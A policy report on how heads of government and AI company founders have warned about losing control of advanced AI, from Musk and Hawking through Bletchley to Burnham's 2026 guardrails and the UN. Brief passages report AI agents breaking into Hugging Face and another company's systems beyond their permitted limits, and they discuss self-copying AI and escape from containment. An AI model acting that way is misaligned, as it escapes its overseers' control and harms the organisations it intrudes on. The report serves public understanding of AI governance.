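# Political leaders' public warnings about AI risk, and what AI company founders say about governing it

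## How worry about advanced AI reached heads of government

Public warnings about advanced artificial intelligence come from politicians, who can make law, and from the founders and heads of the companies that build the technology. Both fear that people may create AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them. Scientists and entrepreneurs discussed this danger for years while politicians mentioned AI only in passing. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, raised it in a speech and gathered 28 countries and the European Union to discuss it. The subject received less attention at a summit in Paris in early 2025, then more again in 2026.

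### Terms, and who can do what

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and also the few companies that train them. The three companies most relevant to this report are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman; Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei; and Google DeepMind, where Demis Hassabis was chief executive in 2023 and is now chair. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, but Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

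Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. One feared route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own, more capable successors. It is called "full" when no human takes part. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains the reasoning, drawing on Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research. Davidson thinks perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company whose AI could match them might run thousands or millions of copies at once, and each generation of models could design the next. AI researchers interviewed about the speed-up have estimated it at between two and 20 times, and Davidson has suggested that far larger leaps are possible. The wide range reflects how little anyone knows, but even a twofold speed-up would halve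 the time testers and lawmakers have.

Among the proposed remedies, pacing means slowing frontier development enough for safety work to keep up. A pause stops frontier training or release for a time, and a halt stops either one until stated conditions are met. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. A voluntary commitment is a promise that no court or regulator can enforce, whereas a binding rule is a law or order with a penalty for breaking it. Critics of new rules often fear regulatory capture, in which the rules end up serving the companies they should restrain.

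A head of government can propose laws, fund public testing and bring other governments to the table, but depends on others to know what the newest models can do. A founder has that knowledge, and decides what to train, how fast, when to release it and whom to let in to check. Britain's state testing institute, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Sunak's government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and advises ministers. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that it was needed because only the developers were testing their models, and the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". But he also said the companies had "trusted the UK with privileged access", and he claimed no power for the institute to demand entry or block a release. Such an institute can find and report a danger, but someone else has to act on it. What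 it can do also depends on its budget. The American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Early remarks, 2014 to 2019

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to "summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework. In the longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, Musk was more tentative, saying he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some oversight, "maybe" at the national and international level.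 The difference is small, but some summaries of politicians' remarks also make them sound firmer than they were, and it matters more there.

Two months later, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the equipment he used to speak, in an interview for *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He described recursive self-improvement without using the term. Such a system would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, disagreed in the same article. He expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time", but admitted that nobody could know what a machine beyond human intelligence would do.

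On 1 September 2017, in a lesson marking the start of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin said that AI brought "colossal opportunities, but also threats that are difficult to predict", and that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records that more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, took his quotations from the state-funded outlet RT. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) gives a slightly different English translation of both remarks. Putin's remark about ruling the world concerned competition between countries, not whether the winner could control the AI it had built.

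Boris Johnson touched on loss of control over AI in September 2019, though mostly as a joke. He asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots that look after the old, or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". In the same speech, he rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and called himself profoundly optimistic (Johnson, 2019, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*). His serious worry was digital surveillance and censorship, which he wanted to address through common global principles and a summit in London the following year. He also said that humans had controlled their earlier inventions, but that this was "not necessarily the case in the digital age". Delegates laughed or looked baffled, according to the AFP report in Dawn, *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019). The speech was hardly a warning about loss of control, but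 it is decent evidence of how odd the subject sounded from a prime minister in 2019.

### 2023: the extinction statement and Bletchley

By the spring of 2023, worry about advanced AI no longer sounded odd. In March, Musk and others signed an open letter urging a halt to developing the next generation of AI. On 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in London. Officials then published a summary of the private meeting, labelled as a joint statement. According to this summary, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats".

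The phrase was new for a document of this kind. Whoever drafted the readout chose it, and readers can't tell from it whether Sunak used the words, who raised the subject, or how likely anyone in the room thought the threat was. It does show that the prime minister's office was willing to put on record that he had discussed the topic with the people who build the technology.

Six days later the same three executives, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called on the world to make reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Mustafa Suleyman and Emad Mostaque, then the heads of Inflection AI and Stability AI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field. The center noted in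 its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed. The politicians who signed included Ted Lieu, a US congressman, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

The organisers kept the text short because they thought people found the most severe risks hard to voice, and they wanted each signatory to see who else shared the worry. The brevity explains why the list of signatories is so broad, but it also limits what can be concluded from it. The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, and signing it did not commit company heads to stop training larger models.

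Some researchers rejected even that much. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and worked at Meta, wrote that AI researchers usually reacted to such prophecies by "face palming". The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had already argued that current AI was nowhere near capable enough to pose these dangers, and that discussing them distracted from near-term harms. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* reports both views and quotes Sunak's reply to the statement, which was much calmer in tone than the readout's wording might suggest. He said that people would be concerned by reports of existential risk and that he wanted them "to be reassured" that the government was looking at it carefully.

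Sunak set out his own view on 26 October 2023, at the Royal Society in London. He began with nearer dangers, saying that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that criminals could use it for cyberattacks and fraud. Then he said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people call superintelligence. He read out the extinction statement, which compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, then added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it now and that some experts thought it would never happen.

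The comparison was a quotation. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported it as Sunak's own claim, which is understandable, since he quoted it with approval, but it left out both the attribution and the qualifications around it. Sunak himself argued that the worst outcome, however unlikely, would have extremely serious consequences, and that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers "themselves warn of these risks". He thus gave the founders' warnings as part of the reason for his own, which is the clearest account any of these leaders gave of how the worry reached them.

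In May Sunak had talked of finding the right "type of regulation", but in October his answer was "not to rush to regulate", because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He offered instead the new institute and an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. The experts consulted for Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that he was still paying too much attention to speculative catastrophe and too little to the harm AI was already doing.

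The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK Government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed to a declaration along with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) states that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It attributes the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system pursues what people actually want.

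An earlier draft, dated 16 October and seen by Milligan and Deutsch (2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*), was blunter. It included a warning that AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text omits this warning and changes the "most dangerous" capabilities to the "most significant" ones. It keeps the word "catastrophic", so the governments still agreed on how bad the harm could be, but they said less about how an AI system might cause it.

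They also agreed to take fairly little action. The declaration commits them to identify shared risks, to build policies that may differ with "national circumstances", and to support a network of safety research. It contains no limit on training and no penalty, so the commitment was voluntary. A later section covers what became of it. Ministers told the UK Parliament about two more concrete results, the launch of Britain's institute and a report on the state of the science that Bengio would lead.

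### Paris, and the turn of 2026

After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, the next summit to attract as much attention was the AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. In its closing text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories called for wider access to AI, a narrower digital divide and attention to AI's energy use. They still mentioned safety, but as one desirable quality among several. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, presented AI as a force for progress and promised heavy investment, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, though he also defended regulation: "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

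Sixty countries signed the declaration, including France, China and India. The United States and Britain did not, as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. Vice President J. D. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Britain gave its reasons only through spokesmen, not through Prime Minister Keir Starmer. One spokesman told reporters that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and, as DW also reported, avoided harder questions about national security.

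The stated reasons for the two refusals differed. Vance objected to restraint, while Britain complained that the statement contained too little about danger. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity", an objection at least compatible with Britain's. It is unclear how far to accept the British explanation. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, but UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it would keep Britain close to its American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it hard to identify anything the government disagreed with. The summit's agenda shows the change of tone more clearly than the missing signatures do.

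Pressure to regulate AI grew again within the year. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians urged Starmer to regulate the most powerful systems. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* summarised their case as a fear that superintelligent AI could become "the most perilous technological development since nuclear weapons". Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer in July 2026, went further than any predecessor when he warned that November that AI might outpace human control. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted him as calling the speed at which the issue had risen in importance since he took office "unbelievable". Trump, however, had rejected international guardrails only two months before.

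Politicians and the industry are now divided among four views. Some leaders, including Burnham, warn that advanced AI is dangerous and want governments to agree on rules and enforce them. Several founders describe the same danger but keep training more capable models, often while asking governments for rules. Vance and Trump see restraint as the greater danger because it could make the United States lose an industry and a race with China. Others want to stop frontier development until someone can show that it is safe to continue.

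## Leaders who warn that AI may outrun human control

On 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the current course of AI development might lead to a loss of control, which Sunak had called an extreme and unlikely case three years earlier. It was Burnham's first appearance before the committee, which brings together the chairs of Parliament's specialist committees. Three weeks earlier, Emmanuel Macron's office had published the Paris Call, a joint appeal for AI safety. Burnham's warning and the Paris Call both rest on the view that governments must secure control over advanced AI before it gets beyond them, though Burnham put it much more bluntly.

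### What Burnham told the committee

After talking to AISI and the heads of AI companies, Burnham thought that AI development might be approaching full or nearly full recursive self-improvement, a process that nobody could fully understand or be sure of controlling. He called this a tipping point, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and asked governments to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Associated Press reported that he wanted human control "at every level" of development.

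He also made a democratic argument. The Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) quoted him before the hearing as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This argument has some force here. If a few companies could set off a process that nobody could later reverse, they would be making that decision for everyone else, and voters cannot remove the head of an AI company.

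Burnham used "tipping point" in two senses. His office described it as the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. But LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he told the MPs AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm". That could happen through fraud and hacking alone, even if every AI system did exactly what its user wanted. Burnham offered evidence that AI is causing more harm and evidence that people are losing control of it, but the first is not always evidence of the second.

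He also told the committee that AI could be "a major force for good". According to The Straits Times, he added that it was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist.

### The AI Security Institute's letter

The strongest evidence for the warning came from the government's own testers at the AI Security Institute. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, gave Burnham their assessment in a four-page letter dated 29 November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read passages to the MPs the next day, and the letter was made public that afternoon at his request (AI Security Institute, 2026).

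AI companies, the directors told him, were now using AI to build their next models, and there was evidence that this was speeding up. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go, including whether it would reach full recursive self-improvement. Even so, that prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". (The Straits Times attributes these words to the letter and the Associated Press attributes them to Burnham, who was reading parts of it aloud, so both may be right.)

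They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They concluded that if development continued as it was going, AI's capabilities might grow "faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they again described this conclusion as highly uncertain.

The conclusion depends on both premises. Rapid progress would be much less worrying if the methods for controlling today's models also worked on far stronger ones, and weak methods would matter less if progress were about to stall. People can measure the rate of progress, but the second premise rests on a lack of evidence that the methods will keep working, and a sceptic could fairly reply that there is no reliable evidence that they will fail, either.

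Medicines regulators require the manufacturer to show that a drug is safe, rather than waiting for somebody else to show that it is dangerous. The argument for treating frontier AI the same way is that the two possible mistakes are unequal. Governments that prepare for a loss of control that never comes will have spent money and perhaps delayed some useful products, but if they fail to prepare and it does come, they may not get a second attempt. International agreements also take years to negotiate, so a government that waits for the uncertainty to clear may start too late. This is the strongest form of Burnham's case, and it holds despite the directors' hedging because it only requires the danger to be plausible. But it justifies preparation in general far more easily than any particular measure, because "highly uncertain" covers a wide range of probabilities. A burdensome restriction on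 research might be sensible if the probability is high and foolish if it is low.

The official tone has changed since Sunak's summit. A government research paper prepared for Bletchley found insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI. According to City AM's *No10*, experts in the Government Office for Science still thought it "highly unlikely", because an AI system would have to "outpace mitigations" and also be able to avoid being switched off. In 2026 the directors came close to concluding that AI might outpace mitigations, but they made no claim about whether it could avoid being switched off. The two documents measure different things, so comparing them does not show that extinction has become more probable. But officials had moved from being unable to rule out an outcome to thinking that current development could produce it.

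The institute has also measured AI's hacking ability. It had found that the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. The fall from eight months to under five raises the yearly increase from nearly threefold to more than fivefold. These tests measure what a model can do when someone asks it to hack, not whether it would ever act against its operators' wishes. But if it did, being good at breaking into computers would make it harder to contain.

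AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its letter was advice from one part of the government to another. Because AISI tests for dangers, it also gains importance when ministers worry about them. There is little sign that this led it to exaggerate its conclusion, which a body seeking attention would probably have qualified less.

### The attack on the benefits ministry

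Burnham also cited a cyberattack in the last week of November that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which handles benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline. He told the committee that AI tools had enabled the attack. He inferred this from "the speed and nature of the activity", and investigators had not yet established who was behind it. LBC reported that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data.

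He added that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the reports came from both public and private organisations, but he gave no breakdown. The count depends on victims recognising and reporting that AI played a part. Some of the increase may come from organisations looking harder, but it would be surprising if that explained all of such a large jump in one month.

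The NCSC had also said earlier in November that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. The Bank of England had warned of risks from frontier models too, and its governor, Andrew Bailey, had called for more international cooperation in testing them.

All of this supports the claim that AI is making cyberattacks easier, but it is much weaker evidence that AI might escape human control. Based on what Burnham told the MPs, the DWP attackers may simply have been people who used AI tools successfully, and the NCSC's warning about China is plainly about a human adversary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, connected the two dangers on the BBC's *Newsnight*. He said he expected a great many hacking incidents in the next year, and that severe ones could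 involve AI programs that copy themselves or operate with nobody in charge.

An incident earlier in 2026 was more relevant to Burnham's argument about control than the attack on the DWP, even though the DWP attack affected far more British voters. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A UK parliamentary committee wrote to ask the government how confident it was in developers' safety tests, what the developers were doing to stop AI systems bypassing containment, and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

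His response to the DWP attack was mostly about defence. He ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review at the ministry and a rapid review of every other department's defences. The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would impose tougher fines for breaking the rules. The bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, but not ministries like the DWP. Ministers offered only an amendment committing them to review whether government services should be covered. The Budget had meanwhile added £500 million to an earlier £200 million for purposes including cyber defences, frontier AI testing and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

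These measures would be worth having even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. The fines apply to the organisations that attackers target and to their suppliers, but Burnham had different proposals for the companies that train frontier models.

### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
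- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The second and third are duties that a government could write into law and inspect. The fourth is a policy aim. The first is the one that addresses the fear of losing control, and it is also the hardest to meet, because AISI's directors had just told Burnham that nobody could reliably promise that result for much more capable systems. A company could publish every test, report every incident and admit every inspector, and still train a model that it could not control. Openness and inspection would at least give outsiders a chance to notice, but the guardrails do not settle whether anyone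 could then stop the company.

Burnham's guardrails also leave out any control over how fast AI develops. In a November essay, Amodei argued that AI legislation should include company risk assessments, tests and audits, outside evaluators, and some means of controlling the speed of frontier AI development. Most of this overlaps heavily with Burnham's list, but on speed the head of an AI company was asking for more restraint than the prime minister was. If capabilities may advance faster than oversight, a government can try to speed up oversight, slow down capabilities, or both, and Burnham's guardrails attempt only to speed up oversight.

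Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Leaders would then agree the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until then to act. If the faster trend in AISI's figures held, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone would grow more than fivefold in the year before the Manchester summit.

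In the meantime, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help in evaluating their models. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its risks.

Two days before the hearing, he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis and asked what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. He also planned to call Altman. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to open themselves up voluntarily, and suggested that Britain make transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would make the second guardrail easier to enforce. It would also test how much the British market matters to companies that could, at least in theory,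 release their newest models elsewhere first.

### Macron and the Paris Call

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) appeared on 9 November, after a day of discussions in Paris. It was a joint text, so it is weaker evidence of Macron's own fears than Burnham's testimony is of Burnham's views. But Macron's office published it, and its tone is very different from that of the summit he hosted in February 2025.

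Its central argument is that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global", because companies develop the models in one country and people use them in many others. The participants therefore concluded that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks by itself. Even if a country forbids its own companies to train a dangerous model, its citizens will still be exposed to one trained abroad.

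The participants agreed on three priorities. They wanted a clear, predictable regulatory framework and immediate results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, and they considered rigorous standards for evaluating models essential. Policymakers, researchers and developers pledged to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools that keep pace with the models.

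Much of this matches the second and third guardrails that Burnham proposed only three weeks later. Two governments that had disagreed over the Paris declaration of 2025 were now asking developers for very similar things. The agreement can be overstated, because transparency and testing are the easiest measures for people with quite different fears to agree on. Someone who worries about fraud wants them as much as someone who worries about superintelligence.

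The Paris text is also far milder about the danger. Its opening paragraphs mention risks in general, and come closest to Burnham's subject when they cite an earlier appeal, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They give as much space to economic and scientific progress, and describe AI systems as "unprecedented drivers" of both. A minister could endorse the whole text whether they believed that AI might soon escape control or mainly wanted businesses to trust AI enough to buy it. Macron has gone further by asking for a new international organisation, which the next section covers.

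### Worried about the technology, and eager to build it

On 2 December a Times Radio presenter asked Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, whether he agreed with an AI expert who had recently told the station that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied. LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* presented this as a statement about extinction, though its opening sentence said only that he had "suggested" as much. The more cautious wording seems right, because Narayan accepted the question's premise but didn't use the word "extinction" himself or say how likely he thought it was.

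Narayan then turned from the end of humanity to industrial policy, and this part of his answer drew less attention. He said that besides the imminent risks of today, he worried about "the most chronic risk" from the last wave of technology, which was that Britain had failed to build it and ended up "beholden to companies elsewhere". He argued that ministers could reduce today's dangers, but would succeed in the long term only "if you build this stuff here, shaped by our values".

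There is a serious argument for warning about AI while also trying to build it, though the two can seem contradictory. A government with no frontier company of its own learns about new models when foreign firms choose to share them. It cannot forbid a training run in another country, and it has little bargaining power when larger powers negotiate. If Britain built advanced AI itself, its ministers would have legal authority over at least some of the people making the dangerous decisions, and British researchers would learn how the systems work by making them. Macron has combined the same two aims since the 2025 summit, and the Paris Call advocates protection from AI alongside more research and wider adoption.

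The United States is a counterexample to Narayan's argument. It already has the domestic capacity he wants, with OpenAI and Anthropic based there, yet its state testing body has a much smaller budget than Britain's, and its president dismisses international guardrails. Hosting AI companies gives a government the power to restrain them, but it can also give it a reason not to, because the country would lose jobs, revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival.

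Britain's own record is more awkward for Narayan, because the country's influence over AI safety comes largely from testing models that other people own. The AI Security Institute describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, and it has extended its research agreement with Google DeepMind. DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, but Google bought it four years later, and Britain has dealt with it as the subsidiary of an American company ever since. To keep a frontier company under British authority, ministers would have to settle who owns it as well as where it is built.

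Testing also has limits, since an institute that relies on voluntary access can lose it. Still, the evidence so far suggests that skilled examiners have given Britain more influence than a national champion would, at much lower cost. A new frontier company would also add a competitor to the race that Burnham says is outpacing oversight, so Narayan's plan might make Britain less dependent without making anyone safer.

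He is also enthusiastic about using AI in government. When LBC asked him about a report that officials were writing policy papers with it, he said he wanted public servants to hand over basic research and writing so that they could concentrate on judgment. That is consistent with Burnham's first guardrail only if the officials actually exercise that judgment.

### Late conversion, or leverage?

The British press had mixed views of Burnham's response, and The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collected many of them. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office in July, and that his learning curve had been "steep". Tom Ough was harsher in UnHerd, writing that it had taken the attack on the DWP and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised", and that the delay reflected poorly on him.

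Burnham partly conceded the point, telling the Liaison Committee that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked him in September to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach. Coxon had accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" when leaving Anthropic, and Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded by calling for a multinational treaty. The headline of AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* suggests that the prime minister's response at the time was milder.

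But his government had begun to act before the DWP attack. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced protective measures jointly with AISI and the NCSC. In late November, Burnham took charge of the subject himself and began to talk about losing control of AI.

In February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In the same speech he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He presented its work mainly as protection against weapons and cyberattacks, but also said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. The officials who briefed Burnham in 2026 were thus continuing work that Kyle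 had described while making light of the fears behind it.

Burnham's late change of mind matters more for whether he will stick to his new view than for whether that view is correct. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought Downing Street felt it needed to "show that it has a grip on the issue", and wondered in passing whether Narayan was the only member of the government who understood AI. If the motive is mainly to look competent after a cyberattack, the interest may fade once the ministry's services are working again. The G20 presidency makes that less likely, because Burnham has told other governments what he wants from them and given them a date.

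Robert Booth, in the Guardian, was more hopeful about Britain's presidency. He expected Burnham to try to act as a powerbroker, and compared him to Harold Macmillan, who was a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev, and to Gordon Brown in the 2008 financial crisis. Both comparisons make Burnham's prospects look better than they are. A go-between needs two sides that want an agreement, and Trump had rejected international guardrails in September. Brown dealt with governments whose banks were already failing, while Burnham has to persuade his counterparts to act against a harm that his own advisers call highly uncertain.

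Ough, despite his criticism, thought Britain had a real chance of gaining leverage. He suggested that it build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and greatly expand its data centres to narrow the gap with the United States and China. AISI's tests lend the idea some support. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in most of 2025. But both models come from Chinese companies, so British developers would be building on systems that others had shaped. And once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them or control who uses them, which would make it very hard to keep the technology away from bad actors, as Burnham's fourth guardrail requires.

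## Leaders who want a world body for AI

Burnham wants elected governments, rather than a few companies, to decide how AI develops. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, applies the same reasoning to countries. Very few states host frontier AI companies, and if only those states made the rules, the others would bear the risks without a say. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

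China, France and the UN's leadership all want more international institutions for AI, but they want them to do different things. An organisation that helps poorer countries adopt AI would be very different from one that inspects the companies building it.

### China's organisation

Xi Jinping, China's president, launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for European standards bodies, highlights two of its principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and AI as a global public good under the UN.

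Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit in South Korea that November. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the official reason was to answer developing countries' calls to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide". The proposal failed to win formal approval in 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), although Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described the organisation as already launched that year.

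Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the organisation, known as WAICO, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. By November, 38 had signed, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), and China had become the first to ratify. Russia accepted the agreement by decree later that month.

WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. SESEC lists its priorities as building members' AI skills, matching countries that need the technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds harmonising technical standards to this list. Poor countries could gain a good deal from these functions, but none of them involves entering an AI company's premises or stopping a training run, so WAICO is a weak remedy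 for loss of control.

### What Xi means by security

The day after the signing, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi did call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control", words that out of context could have been Burnham's.

The word "security" is a difficulty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Chinese officials apply it to political stability as well as to accidents. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a chatbot gave users forbidden political answers, Chinese officials would therefore consider it a security failure, even if the chatbot did exactly what its operator wanted. Similarly, a model could be "controllable" in the political sense even if nobody could shut it down.

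In the same passage, Xi asked for more security against AI itself but opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The Business Times' *Waico* interprets the phrase as a rebuke to American policy. The United States restricts exports to China of the advanced chips used to train AI, citing national security.

On 24 September, Xi told Trump at the White House that their two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He was probably referring to a danger that both governments face. It would be too cynical to read "human control" as a code for censorship, since he is very unlikely to have been asking the Americans to help him police Chinese chatbots.

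Still, he gives more attention to development. In the Shanghai speech he put innovation first and security second, and his promises were about access: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. When Xi hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meetings in Shenzhen that November, he discussed AI entirely in terms of growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026) he wanted cooperation on AI to "turn strengths in innovation into drivers of growth". He also said there that prosperity depends on security, and security on stability, but he was talking about peace in the region. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he urged APEC leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI".

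Xi's appeal at APEC was for commercial cooperation on AI, which is not very surprising at an economic forum. The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* could mislead readers about this, because it set his appeal beside growing pressure on world powers to address AI's risks.

### The Security Council hears the founders

The UN had been working on AI for three years by then. The Security Council first discussed it in 2023, when China said AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired another session in 2024. Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body in 2023, and the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

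France called the session of 23 September 2026, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, later explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered another company's systems without permission, although both companies had promised to secure their models better. Barrot concluded that models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident. These incidents gave the Council a better basis for a meeting than speculation about superintelligence, because they had already happened and crossed borders.

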